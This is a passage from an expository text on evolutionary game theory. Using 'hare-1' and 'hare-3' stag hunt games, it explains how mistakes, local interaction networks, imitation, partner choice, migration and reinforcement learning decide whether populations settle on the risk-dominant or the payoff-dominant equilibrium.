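Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, points out that the argument holds only if the population is large enough. With four hunters in the hare-3 game, a single hare hunter reduces the average payoff from stag to 8/3, which is low enough to make everyone switch to hare. It therefore takes one mistake to leave joint stag but two to leave joint hare, so joint hare is stochastically stable. With six or eight hunters, two mistakes are enough in either direction. Stag has a clear advantage with about a dozen or more hunters.

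The result also depends on all players revising at once. Miękisz shows that if only one player revises at a time and the chance of a mistake is small but fixed, a sufficiently large population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. When players revise one at a time, two stag hunters who meet by luck can convert only one other player before everyone gets a new partner, and the next day all three will probably meet hare hunters.

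Playing more rounds before reconsidering also makes a misleading success less likely. If the hunters in the hare-3 game reconsider after ten rounds, the two stag hunters have to meet in at least eight of them to average more than 3. The chance of that among 100 hunters is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Joint stag remains stochastically stable only because this chance is above zero and the definition lets mistakes become even rarer. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) shows that the two models disagree because of how common such luck is relative to mistakes. If lucky meetings are more common than the mistakes needed to cross the critical share, they cause most changes and favour stag. But if people play so many rounds that such luck almost never occurs, mistakes cause most changes and favour the risk-dominant action.

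Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million computer simulations of cases between these extremes. They placed 20 to 60 players on a ring, and each player copied the action of the most successful player he could observe. The critical share was 58 per cent, and the chance of a mistake was between 1 and 10 per cent. The more partners each player had per round, the less likely the population was to coordinate on the better equilibrium. The timing of revisions made little difference, but each player had at least a 90 per cent chance of revising in every round, so the simulations did not come close to Miękisz's case, in which one player revises at a time.

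### Slips and experiments

Mistake counting assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman doubt this. If mistakes are experiments, hunters have little reason to experiment when everyone hunts stag, because they already get the highest payoff in the game, but they might experiment when everyone hunts hare, in the hope of something better.

Suppose a hare-3 hunter errs with probability ε when hare is the better choice, but only ε⁴ when stag is. If ε is 10 per cent, the hunter makes one mistake in 10,000 choices at joint stag. Leaving joint stag still takes 25 mistakes, but the probability of all 25 is now proportional to (ε⁴)²⁵, or ε¹⁰⁰. Leaving joint hare takes 76 mistakes, and their probability is proportional to ε⁷⁶, which is larger. The population therefore leaves joint hare more easily and spends almost all its time hunting stag. In Bergin and Lipman's terms,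 the basin of joint stag is smaller but deeper.

They prove more generally that any state a population could settle into without mistakes is the long-run result for some set of small error rates. The error rates have to shrink at different speeds, though. If hunters at joint stag always made a tenth as many mistakes as hunters at joint hare, joint hare would still be the long-run result in the hare-3 game once mistakes became rare enough, because a constant factor can't make up for 51 extra mistakes.

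van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, reply that a theory of why people err can rule out such convenient error rates. Their players have a trembling hand that they can steady with effort. Avoiding mistakes altogether would take unlimited effort, so players accept a few, and they take more care where a mistake would cost more. With one cost function from their paper, the chance of a mistake is

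**δ / (δ + L)**

where L is the payoff that the mistake would lose and δ (delta) measures how hard it is to be careful. In the hare-3 game, a mistake costs 1 at joint stag and 3 at joint hare. If δ is 0.1, hunters err about 9 per cent of the time at joint stag and 3 per cent at joint hare. Joint hare is therefore harder to leave both because it takes more mistakes and because each is less likely. As care becomes easier, both rates fall, but one stays at most three times the other, so counting mistakes still gives the right answer.

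The same reasoning applies to any symmetric game with two players and two actions, because a player always loses more payoff from a mistake in the risk-dominant equilibrium than in the other one. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result depends on players considering the payoff they would lose when they decide how careful to be, and that the cost of control isn't essential.

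The disagreement is therefore about what mistakes are. If they are slips, people should make fewer of them when they have more to lose, which helps joint hare last in the hare-3 game. If they are experiments by dissatisfied people, they should be more common where payoffs are low, which makes joint hare less likely to last in that game. The two views don't conflict in the hare-1 game, because hunters at joint stag have both the highest payoff and the most to lose.

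### Climbing out one mistake at a time

Under the logit rule, which quantal response equilibrium applied to a single play, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In *logit dynamics*, hunters reconsider one at a time and apply this rule to the current share of stag hunters. Since only one hunter changes at a time, the population can't jump over the critical share and has to reach it through a run of mistakes. The likelihood of such a run depends on both the number of mistakes and the payoff lost in each.

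In the hare-3 game, the first hunter to leave joint hare loses 3. The loss for each later hunter falls steadily to zero at the critical share, three quarters of the way to joint stag, so it averages 1.5. The first hunter to leave joint stag loses 1, and the loss falls to zero a quarter of the way to joint hare, averaging 0.5. Multiplying distance by average loss gives 1.125 for leaving joint hare and 0.125 for leaving joint stag, a ratio of nine to one, compared with about three to one when only mistakes are counted. The risk-dominant equilibrium, joint hare, is still harder to leave, and the ratio is the same as that between the products of losses that defined risk dominance.

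Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, describe another slow process, but one that can end at joint stag even when hare is risk-dominant. Each player has an *aspiration level*, the payoff he considers good enough. Now and then he compares this level with his recent average payoff, which luck can raise or lower. If the average falls short, he abandons his strategy and copies that of a randomly chosen person instead of working out a best response. There is a small chance that he copies wrongly.

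Successful hunters give up their current action less often, so the better action tends to spread. But luck leads some people to abandon a good choice and others to keep a bad one. Once a copying mistake introduces the first stag hunter, luck alone can carry the population past the critical share, much as it can in the Moran process.

Let g(stag) and g(hare) be the chances that a hunter of each kind gives up when he reconsiders. Both can depend on the share of stag hunters. In a large population with rare copying mistakes, joint stag wins if

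**the average of ln g(hare) is greater than the average of ln g(stag)**

where each average covers all shares from 0 to 1. This criterion depends on how much more often one kind of hunter gives up at each point, whereas a count of mistakes uses only the point at which the advantage changes sides.

To see how stag can win the hare-3 game, suppose luck adds or subtracts up to 0.5, and hunters also have a 1 per cent chance of giving up for unrelated reasons. If they aspire to 3.5, even the luckiest hare hunt is not good enough, so hare hunters always give up when they reconsider. Stag hunters do too as long as fewer than 75 per cent of the population hunts stag, because their average payoff is then below 3. Neither action has an advantage, and the population drifts. Above 75 per cent, stag hunters give up less often than hare hunters, so the population moves towards joint stag, and the criterion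 selects that equilibrium.

If the same hunters aspire to only 2.5, a hare always satisfies them and the criterion selects hare, so low aspirations can keep a population at the worse equilibrium.

Binmore and Samuelson prove that when one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, it is always selected, so muddlers in the hare-1 game end up hunting stag. In other games, the result depends on the aspiration level and the kind of luck, both of which might evolve. When they let learning rules of this type compete, they find conditions under which the surviving rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

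### How long is the long run?

A stochastically stable equilibrium may take a very long time to appear. Suppose everyone hunts hare in the hare-1 game, where the hunters should eventually switch to stag. Each hunter chooses once a day and corrects a mistake the next day unless enough others made it too. The table gives the average wait before enough of them mistakenly hunt stag on the same day.

| Chance of a mistake | Ten hunters (4 mistakes needed) | 100 hunters (26 mistakes needed) |
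|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 years | 8 × 10²⁵ years |
| 5% | 2.7 years | 1 billion years |
| 10% | 78 days | 670 years |
| 20% | 8 days | 11 days |

With 100 hunters and a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, the prediction that stag will win is correct but useless, because the wait would exceed the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Binmore and Samuelson call this time scale the *ultralong run*, to distinguish it from the long run, in which a population settles at an equilibrium that depends on where it started.

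Cooperation can also last because switching equilibria takes so long. In the hare-3 game, joint stag is not stochastically stable, but 100 hunters who err 1 per cent of the time will keep hunting stag for about 2 × 10²⁴ years on average. Over any period that matters to them, the starting point determines what they hunt.

This objection applies most strongly to models that need many mistakes at once. In the model of Robson and Vega-Redondo, 100 hunters with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake leave joint hare in the hare-3 game after about 530 days on average, because they need only two mistakes and a lucky meeting. Muddling is also much faster than mistake counting suggests. In Binmore and Samuelson's example with 100 players, 33 must switch and the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000. The expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in the model of Mailath and colleagues and about 3 × 10⁵ with muddling.

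### When mistakes are not so rare

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, question whether mistakes need to be so rare. Theorists let the error rate shrink to zero because this makes the stable equilibrium easy to identify. At a moderate error rate, a population might favour the same equilibrium almost as strongly and reach it much sooner. Earlier work had found fast selection when players respond to small samples or interact with only a few neighbours. Kreindler and Young show that selection can also be fast when everyone responds to the whole population.

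They use logit dynamics and measure noise by the *initial error rate*, which is the chance that a hunter chooses stag when everyone else hunts hare. In the hare-1 game, suppose this rate is 5 per cent, which corresponds to a precision λ of about 2.9. Some hunters then choose stag by mistake, and each one makes the next mistake cheaper:

| Current share of stag hunters | Cost of choosing stag | Chance that a hunter who reconsiders chooses stag |
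|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5% |
| 6% | 0.76 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 36% |
| 25% | 0 | 50% |

The chance that a hunter chooses stag is always higher than the share of hunters already hunting it, so that share keeps growing without any rare coincidence. After hunters have reconsidered about nine times each on average, 99 per cent of a large population hunts stag. Mistakes hardly disturb this new equilibrium, because hunting hare lowers a hunter's payoff by 3 and hunters choose it only about once in 7,000 decisions.

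If the initial error rate is 2 per cent, the share of the population hunting stag stops growing at about 3.3 per cent, because hunters who reconsider then choose stag no more often than that. The population stays near joint hare until an unusual run of mistakes moves it further towards stag, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of hunters. The threshold for the hare-1 game is an initial error rate of about 2.7 per cent, above which the expected wait has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the population.

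Fast selection requires a higher error rate when the two equilibria are more evenly matched. But Kreindler and Young prove that selection is fast in any game with a risk-dominant equilibrium once the initial error rate reaches about 12 per cent. At error rates around 5 per cent, selection in their examples typically takes 20 to 50 revisions per player, about as many as in models where people interact only with neighbours.

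Fast selection at moderate noise depends on hunters making more mistakes when a mistake loses them less payoff. If the error rate stayed at 5 per cent regardless of the payoff lost, the share of stag hunters in the hare-1 game would stop at about 5 per cent. At a constant error rate, a large population would cross the critical share quickly only if hunters erred more than a quarter of the time.

It also works against cooperation in the hare-3 game. If hunters choose hare 5 per cent of the time when everyone else hunts stag, an established stag hunt collapses as fast as one forms in the hare-1 game. Hunters with an error rate below 2.7 per cent could keep the stag hunt going for a very long time.

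Kreindler and Young point out that a large population behaves the same way without mistakes if each player has a fixed personal liking for one action or the other. In the hare-1 game, an initial error rate of 5 per cent then means that one hunter in twenty likes hunting stag enough to do it alone. Those hunters go first, which makes stag attractive to people who like it slightly less, and so on until almost everyone hunts stag.

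## Does it matter who meets whom?

In most of the models so far, each hunter could meet anyone in the population. The first few stag hunters therefore nearly always met hare hunters and came home with nothing. Real people deal mostly with relatives, neighbours and colleagues. A small group whose members hunt stag with each other can do well while everyone else hunts hare, and the habit may then spread to the people around them.

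### Neighbours on a circle

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied players who play only with a few neighbours. In the simplest case, the players stand in a circle and each plays with the person on either side. Each hunter must choose the same animal with both neighbours, and he responds to what they hunted the day before. If only one of them hunted stag, hunting stag gives him 4 with that neighbour and 0 with the other, an average of 2.

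In the hare-1 game, that is better than a hare, so one stag-hunting neighbour is enough to persuade him. Suppose everyone hunts hare except two hunters who stand next to each other:

1. Each of the two has the other as a neighbour, so both keep hunting stag.
2. The hare hunters on either side of the pair now have one stag-hunting neighbour each, so they switch. Four hunters in a row hunt stag.
3. The next two hunters are now in the same position and switch as well. The row grows by two each day until it closes the circle.

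In the hare-3 game, an average payoff of 2 is less than the payoff from hunting hare, so a single hare-hunting neighbour makes a stag hunter switch to hare. Two adjacent hare hunters then convert the whole circle in the same way.

Hunters on a circle therefore tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, as they do when everyone meets everyone and mistakes are rare, but they reach it much faster. Suppose that in the hare-1 game each hunter errs on 1 per cent of days. A given pair of neighbours errs together once in 10,000 days, but a circle of 100 hunters has 100 pairs, so some pair errs together about once in 100 days. Stag hunting then takes another 49 days to spread around the circle. When hunters respond to the whole population, the same change takes about 8 × 10²⁵ years.

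Stag hunting doesn't take longer to spread around a larger circle. Among 10,000 hunters, some pair errs together about once a day, and the resulting groups of stag hunters grow until they meet. Stag hunting covers 99 per cent of the circle in about seven months, and would do so just as quickly among a million hunters. Ellison concluded that history largely determines what a large population does when everyone meets everyone, but that evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with only a few neighbours.

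This speed hurts cooperation in the hare-3 game. Cooperation that would outlast the universe in a well-mixed population of 100 collapses within months on a circle. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment with three-player games in which players on a circle also ended up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, while fixed groups quickly reached the payoff-dominant one.

The same argument works with more neighbours. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains that if each player has k neighbours on either side, k mistakes are enough to let the risk-dominant action spread, whatever the population size N. Removing it takes at least N/(k + 1) mistakes, because any k + 1 adjacent players who still use it will bring it back.

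The difference also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection about error rates. Among 100 well-mixed hunters in the hare-3 game, error rates of ε at joint hare and ε⁴ at joint stag were enough to make joint stag the long-run result. On the circle with two neighbours each, two adjacent mistakes still end the stag hunt, with a probability proportional to ε⁸. Leaving joint hare takes at least 50 mistakes, with a probability proportional to ε⁵⁰, so joint hare is the long-run result again. Weidenholzer credits this argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi.

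In games with more than two actions, placing players on a circle can also change which equilibrium the population reaches. In Young's three-action game, rare mistakes lead a well-mixed population to B, but they lead players on a circle to C, the equilibrium with the highest payoff. Each player on the circle responds to two neighbors, so C spreads for the same reason it did when players judged by samples of two.

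### How far an action can spread

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked the same question about networks of any shape. He considered an infinite population in which each player has a limited number of neighbours and responds to their actions. The *contagion threshold* of a network is the highest critical share at which an action can spread from some finite group to everybody without further mistakes.

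Stag in the hare-1 game and hare in the hare-3 game both require a quarter of a player's neighbours to make the same choice, so the last column below applies to both.

| Network | Contagion threshold | Does an action that needs a quarter of the neighbours spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | Yes |
| Grid, eight neighbours each, including diagonal ones | 3/8 | Yes |
| Grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 | Only if players who are indifferent adopt it |
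| Hierarchy, one superior and four subordinates each | 1/5 | No |
| Row of villages with four people each | 1/5 | No |

In the row of villages, each person has five neighbours, three in his own village and one in each village next door. If one of the villages next door starts hunting stag, one of his five neighbours hunts stag, so hunting stag would pay him 0.8 on average. Hare pays 1 in the hare-1 game, so he and the rest of his village keep hunting hare.

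Morris calls a group *p-cohesive* if each member has at least a fraction p of his neighbours inside it. A sufficiently cohesive group of hare hunters can resist the spread of stag hunting, but cohesion can also protect stag hunters in the hare-3 game. If two adjacent villages hunt stag, each villager has four stag-hunting neighbours out of five and earns 3.2 on average, more than a hare is worth. A single village could not sustain stag hunting, because its members would have only three such neighbours out of five and earn 2.4. The two villages can keep hunting stag indefinitely among neighbours who never join them, as long as nobody errs.

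No network has a contagion threshold above one half. To see why, suppose people adopt a new action one at a time, and count the links between adopters and non-adopters. If a person adopts only when more than half of his neighbours already have, he removes more of these links than he adds, so the count falls by at least one with each adoption. It starts at a finite number and can't go below zero, so the action stops spreading after finitely many people have adopted it.

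In the hare-3 game, hunting stag is a best response only if at least three quarters of a player's neighbours hunt stag, so a finite group of stag hunters can't convert an infinite population of best responders on any network. Local interaction can protect stag hunting in that game, but stag hunting can spread only through something other than best responses.

Morris also gives two conditions that together bring the threshold close to one half. One is that people far from the starting group all have roughly the same proportion of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. The other is *low neighbour growth*, meaning the number of people within n steps of someone grows more slowly than exponentially. This happens when friends of friends tend to be friends already. If an action spreads too fast early on, it reaches people who have little to do with each other, so each has too few neighbours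 using it.

Real acquaintance networks may not meet the second condition. Morris cites Stanley Milgram's finding from the 1960s that a typical pair of Americans was five steps apart. The country then had about 200 million people, each with perhaps 500 acquaintances. If they had stood in a circle and each had known only the nearest 500, a typical pair would have been 200,000 steps apart. However, a few long-distance links need not stop contagion. Morris constructs a network in which such links make neighbour growth arbitrarily fast, but the threshold stays close to one half because most of each person's neighbours are local.

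The threshold is also a demanding test because it requires one group to convert everyone by itself. *Interactive contagion* considers populations in which each player starts with some chance of using the risk-dominant action. If players interact with their nearest neighbours and the population is large enough, everyone ends up using it. Scattered groups can help each other spread the action even when none could spread it alone.

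Occasional mistakes can also spread stag hunting. Suppose a hare is worth 1.5 and hunters on a grid have four neighbours each. Four stag hunters in a square have two stag-hunting neighbours each and earn 2 on average, so they keep hunting stag. The hare hunters next to the square have only one each and would earn 1 by switching, so they keep hunting hare. But if one of them hunts stag by mistake, the hare hunter beside him on the same side of the square has two stag-hunting neighbours and switches too. Each further mistake can add a whole row. The mistakes don't have to happen at once, because the larger group is stable between them. Weidenholzer reports Ellison's result that the expected wait on such a grid does not depend on population size either.

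### Copying a successful neighbour

A best responder at the edge of a group of stag hunters considers what he would earn there, with hare hunters on his other side, while an imitator looks at what other people earn. Suppose each hunter in the hare-3 game plays with his two neighbours on the circle, then copies whoever had the best average payoff among the people he can see, including himself.

Three stag hunters in a row earn 2, 4 and 2. The outer two can see the middle one, so they keep hunting stag even though they would earn more by hunting hare. The hare hunters next to them see only an outer stag hunter, who earned 2, so they keep hunting hare and the group stays the same size.

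If each hunter can see two places in each direction but still plays only with his immediate neighbours, the hare hunters at the edge can see the middle stag hunter, who earned 4, and they copy him. The row of stag hunters grows from three to five, then to seven, until everyone hunts stag. Among 100 hunters, three mistakes are enough to move the group away from everyone hunting hare, but moving it away from everyone hunting stag takes at least 34, because every row of three stag hunters has to be broken up.

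*Contagion and Efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008) generalises this to arbitrary networks. If players can see somewhat beyond the people they play with and interaction is not too global, the payoff-dominant action is the only one that can spread from a small group to everyone, even if the other action is risk-dominant. In Weidenholzer's summary, "not too global" means the network contains more separate neighbourhoods than its smallest neighbourhood has players. On a circle where each player has k neighbours on either side, a population larger than (2k + 1)² is enough.

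Stag hunting can sometimes spread among imitators who see no further than their partners. With k neighbours on either side, a hare hunter at the edge can see k stag hunters in a row. The furthest of these has him as its only hare-hunting partner, so it earns 4 − 2/k on average. This is 2 if k is 1, 3 if k is 2, and 3.33 if k is 3. In the hare-3 game, stag hunting therefore spreads among imitators with three neighbours on either side, although it can't spread among best responders.

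The same calculation can be done for a straight border between a large area of stag hunters and a large area of hare hunters. It shows how much depends on the rule people follow:

| Network | Best responders: stag advances if a hare is worth less than | Best responders: hare advances if a hare is worth more than | Imitators: stag advances if a hare is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, two neighbours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
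| Circle, six neighbours | 2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Grid, four neighbours | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grid, eight neighbours | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When people imitate, hare hunting never spreads across such a border, because a stag hunter at the edge can always see another stag hunter further in who earns 4. If imitators can see one row beyond their partners, stag hunting spreads on all four networks whenever a hare is worth less than 4.

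These results require large populations. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues simulated imitators on a ring and showed how much population size matters. The table gives the share of time spent at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, counting only periods when everyone used the same action.

| Condition | When it holds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Players see further than their possible partners | 74.7% | 39.0% |
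| The population is larger than (2k + 1)² | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 51.1% |

In these simulations, larger neighbourhoods made the better equilibrium less likely, whereas in the calculation above they helped stag hunting spread. The difference comes from population size, as only about 11 per cent of the simulations met the size condition. With ten neighbours on either side in a population of 40, each player meets half the population, so there is hardly room for a group of stag hunters who mostly meet each other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical result as showing that a larger radius favours the risk-dominant action. Weidenholzer, who co-wrote that result, states the opposite for large populations, and the arithmetic supports him.

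What players can see matters most when a hunt needs every neighbour. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, study games in which the lowest individual effort limits the group's output. If players see only the people they play with, inefficient conventions arise in any network. A hare hunter in such a game ruins the hunt for all his neighbours, so he never sees a stag hunter succeed.

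In *Coordination under Global Random Interaction and Local Imitation* (Khan, 2013), each player meets a random member of the population but sees only the results of his neighbours on a network. Khan's example is a labour market in which employers pair workers at random, and workers hear from their acquaintances how well hard work paid off. As in the model of Robson and Vega-Redondo, two players who hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet can start the shift to joint stag. Joint stag is always stochastically stable, but joint hare may be too if some players observe very few others. Joint stag is the only stochastically stable outcome if everyone observes at least four others, or if everyone observes the same number.

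These imitators all copy the single best result and ignore the stag hunters at the edge who did badly. That mistake helps them here because copying the best result leads to an outcome that is better for everyone, but the same rule could make people copy a lucky gambler.

### Finding other stag hunters

In reality, people also decide whom to deal with. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2004), Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle studied how such choices might develop. Their players first meet at random, and the payoffs they get from each other determine whom they meet later, so a network forms without anybody planning it.

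In a simple version, each hunter gives every other hunter a weight, which starts at 1. Every day he visits someone, with a probability proportional to that person's weight, and adds the payoff to that weight. A stag hunter who visits a hare hunter gets nothing, so the weight doesn't change. If he visits another stag hunter, the weight goes up by 4. A hare hunter in the running games gets the same payoff from everyone, so he has no reason to prefer either kind of partner.

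Suppose a stag hunter in the hare-3 game can visit four other stag hunters and five hare hunters. At first his chance of visiting a stag hunter is 4 in 9, so his average payoff from hunting stag is 1.78, and he would do better hunting hare. The chance rises to 8 in 13 after one successful visit and to 16 in 21, or 76 per cent, after three, which is just above the critical share. He needs between five and six visits on average to make three successful ones, if nobody changes what he hunts in the meantime.

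Skyrms and Pemantle conclude that which equilibrium the hunters reach depends on how fast they change partners compared with how fast they change what they hunt. If the stag hunter reconsiders after his first visit, he compares 1.78 with 3 and gives up hunting stag. If he waits two weeks, he has probably found the other stag hunters, and hare hunters who look at the payoffs from these visits will want to copy him. Changing partners quickly lets stag hunters find each other before they give up, while changing partners slowly makes the model behave much like one with a fixed network.

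Memory also affects who ends up with whom. Pemantle and Skyrms's *Network formation by reinforcement learning* models players who gradually forget the past, so recent visits count for more. The players always end up in small, stable cliques, but the time this takes is very sensitive to how fast they forget. At some rates of forgetting, the cliques would form too late for anyone to observe them.

### When partners are costly

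Players may also choose partners more deliberately. In Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo's model, each player chooses an action and which other players to link to, and pays for each link he forms. In Weidenholzer's simplified version, only the player who pays for a link earns anything from it, and his payoff is the total over all his links.

Suppose a link costs κ (kappa) in the hare-3 game. A hare hunter gains 3 − κ from every link, so he links to everyone as long as κ is below 3. A stag hunter gains 4 − κ from a link to another stag hunter and would lose κ on a link to a hare hunter, so he links only to other stag hunters. If a share s of the others hunts stag, stag is the better choice when s(4 − κ) is greater than 3 − κ. The critical share is therefore

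**(3 − κ) / (4 − κ)**

| Cost of a link | Critical share in the hare-3 game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 33% |

When mistakes are rare and the population is large, everyone ends up hunting hare if a link costs less than 2 and stag if it costs more. Higher link costs favor stag because they take a large part of a hare hunter's profit on every partner, while stag hunters save the cost of links to hare hunters. In the hare-1 game, everyone ends up hunting stag at any link cost that still leaves stag hunters a profit.

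In the model, a hare hunter earns nothing without partners. That makes little sense for hunting hares, but it would make sense for a computer program that is useful only for exchanging files.

Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts changed the model so that players choose links and actions separately, both players must agree to a new link, and a deduction for the link comes out of both players' payoffs. When the deduction is small, play still leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but when it is large, both equilibria are stochastically stable. Weidenholzer attributes this to links and actions changing separately. Two linked players can adopt the other action by mistake, and others then join them one at a time. This gradual change can happen in both directions, so neither equilibrium has the advantage. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, a large enough number of players has to switch first, and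 then everyone else follows at once.

Even when links subtract little from payoffs, players can still end up hunting stag if nobody can keep many links. Suppose links are free in the hare-3 game, but each of 100 hunters can have at most five. Once five people hunt stag, anyone else can earn 20 by linking to all five and hunting stag, compared with 15 from hunting hare. The five have four stag-hunting partners each and earn 16. Without the limit, about three quarters of the population would have to hunt stag to make it worthwhile. Mathias Staudigl and Weidenholzer found that players settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium only if they can have many links and each link subtracts little from their payoffs.

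### Moving away

Players can also change partners by moving. In Jeffrey Ely's model, which Weidenholzer also describes, players live in one of two places and interact only with people in the same place. When a player reconsiders, he picks the combination of place and action that would have given him the best average payoff.

Suppose 100 hunters live in one valley and hunt hare in the hare-3 game, while a second valley is empty. One of them moves to the empty valley by mistake and hunts stag. He earns less than before, since he has no partner. But the next hunter who reconsiders can get 4 instead of 3 by joining him, so he goes too, and eventually everyone follows. One mistake is thus enough to switch the whole population from hare to stag. If they all hunt stag, however, nobody joins a hare hunter in the empty valley. To end the stag hunt, about a quarter of the population would have to hunt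 hare by mistake in the valley where everyone lives. Joint stag is therefore stochastically stable.

On a fixed circle, a hare hunter made his stag-hunting neighbours switch to hare. Here they can leave him behind instead.

Free movement favours stag while nearly free links favour hare, a difference Weidenholzer traces to how the models combine payoffs. Ely's hunters care about their average payoff, so they prefer one partner who hunts stag to 98 who hunt hare. If they cared about the total, as Goyal and Vega-Redondo's players do, they would compare 4 from the stag hunter with 294 from the hare hunters and stay where they were.

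Jörg Oechssler studied the effect of the population's starting choices rather than later mistakes. If at least one place settles on stag, everybody moves there, so many small places give cooperation more chances than one large one. Suppose each of 100 hunters in the hare-3 game starts with stag or hare with equal probability. If they all live together, the chance that more than three quarters start with stag is less than one in a million. If they live in 20 groups of five, the chance that at least one group starts with five stag hunters is 47 per cent.

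Moving works less well when the better place can fill up. Anwar added a limit on how many people can live in each place and found that the result depends on how tight it is. With 100 hunters in two valleys and the payoffs of the hare-3 game, the limit matters as follows:

| Room in each valley | Mistakes needed to start a stag hunt in the emptier valley | Mistakes needed to end a stag hunt in a full valley | Long-run result |
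|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 of 40 hunters | 15 of 60 hunters | Both valleys hunt hare |
| 80 | 15 of 20 hunters | 20 of 80 hunters | One valley hunts stag, the other hare |

The outcome changes when a valley has room for more than 75 people. A stag hunt can then start while few people live there, and it becomes harder to end once the valley has filled up. The people who can't get in keep hunting hare. With room for 80, 20 people earn 3 each while the rest earn 4. In a related model, Andreas Blume and Ted Temzelides found that people who can move typically earn more than those who can't.

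## Can a pair learn to cooperate by trial and error?

Hunters who can't change partners or move to another valley may still learn to cooperate. Suppose the same two hunters meet every day. Neither knows the payoff table or considers what the other earns. Each becomes more likely to repeat a choice that turned out well and less likely to repeat one that turned out badly. This is *reinforcement learning*, which psychologists trace to Edward Thorndike's animal experiments at the end of the nineteenth century. These hunters keep adjusting, unlike newcomers who judge from a small sample and then stick to one choice. Because both are adjusting, what each learns about stag hunting depends partly on how his own past choices have changed the other's behavior.

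### Aspirations and lucky runs

In 2002 Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published a model in which each player judges results against an aspiration level, like Binmore and Samuelson's muddlers, but adjusts his own habits instead of copying someone else. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) replicated the model and explained what outcomes it leads to.

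Each player hunts stag with some probability. After every round he compares his payoff with his aspiration:

**s = (payoff − aspiration) / (largest possible gap between a payoff and the aspiration)**

Let p be the probability the player gave to the action he just took, and let l be his learning rate, between 0 and 1. If s is positive, p rises by l × s × (1 − p). If s is negative, p falls by l × |s| × p.

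Suppose two players in the hare-1 game aspire to 2, have a learning rate of 0.5 and start with an even chance of hunting stag. One round can change a player's chance of hunting stag in three ways:

- If both hunt stag, he gets 4 and is as pleased as he can be. His chance of hunting stag rises to 75 per cent.
- If he hunts stag alone, he gets nothing, and the chance falls to 25 per cent.
- If he hunts hare, he gets 1, which disappoints him. The chance of hare falls, so the chance of stag rises to 62.5 per cent.

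Each successive joint stag hunt raises both players' probability of hunting stag, from 50 per cent to 75, 88, 94 and so on, though it never reaches 100. The chance that such a run starts in the first round and never ends is about 8 per cent. If a run breaks, the players can start another. Macy and Flache found that pairs "locked in" to cooperation in this way, and in some of their experiments this happened every time.

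Izquierdo and colleagues proved in earlier work that a pair is certain to lock in to joint cooperation eventually if both players aspire to more than they can guarantee themselves and joint cooperation satisfies them. In the running games, that means aspiring to more than the payoff from a hare but less than 4. Players who aspire to less than the payoff from a hare can also lock in to joint hare, and where they start affects which outcome they reach. Players who aspire to more than 4 are never satisfied, so they never settle.

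"Eventually" can be a long time. When players learn slowly, luck averages out, and the average change in their probabilities shows where they are heading. For two players who start with the same chance of hunting stag, it gives these results:

| Aspiration | Hare-1 game | Hare-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Stag from above 25%, otherwise hare | Stag from above 75%, otherwise hare |
| 0.5 | Stag from above 17%, otherwise hare | Stag from above 83%, otherwise hare |
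| 2 | Stag from any start | Hare from any start below 100% |
| 3.5 | Both hover around 59% stag | Both hover around 33% stag |

In the top row, no outcome disappoints the players, and the tipping points equal the critical shares. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that this kind of learning is related to the replicator equation, so a pair of slow learners behaves like a large population of imitators.

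Raising the players' aspirations to 2 has opposite effects in the two games. When a hare is worth 1, catching one now disappoints them, which pushes them towards stag. When it is worth 3, catching one still pleases them, but hunting stag alone now disappoints them, so they give up stag.

With an aspiration of 3.5, players are disappointed by hunting hare in both games. In the hare-3 game, hunting stag together beats their aspiration by only 0.5, while hunting it alone falls short by 3.5. Even with a learning rate of 0.5, hunting stag alone once halves a player's chance of hunting it again, and hunting it together closes only a fourteenth of the gap between that chance and certainty. Both players need 26 rounds in a row without a mismatch to go from a 33 to a 90 per cent chance of hunting stag, and at first nearly half of all rounds are mismatches. Macy and Flache call this kind of hovering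 a *self-correcting* equilibrium, which the players can escape only through a lucky run.

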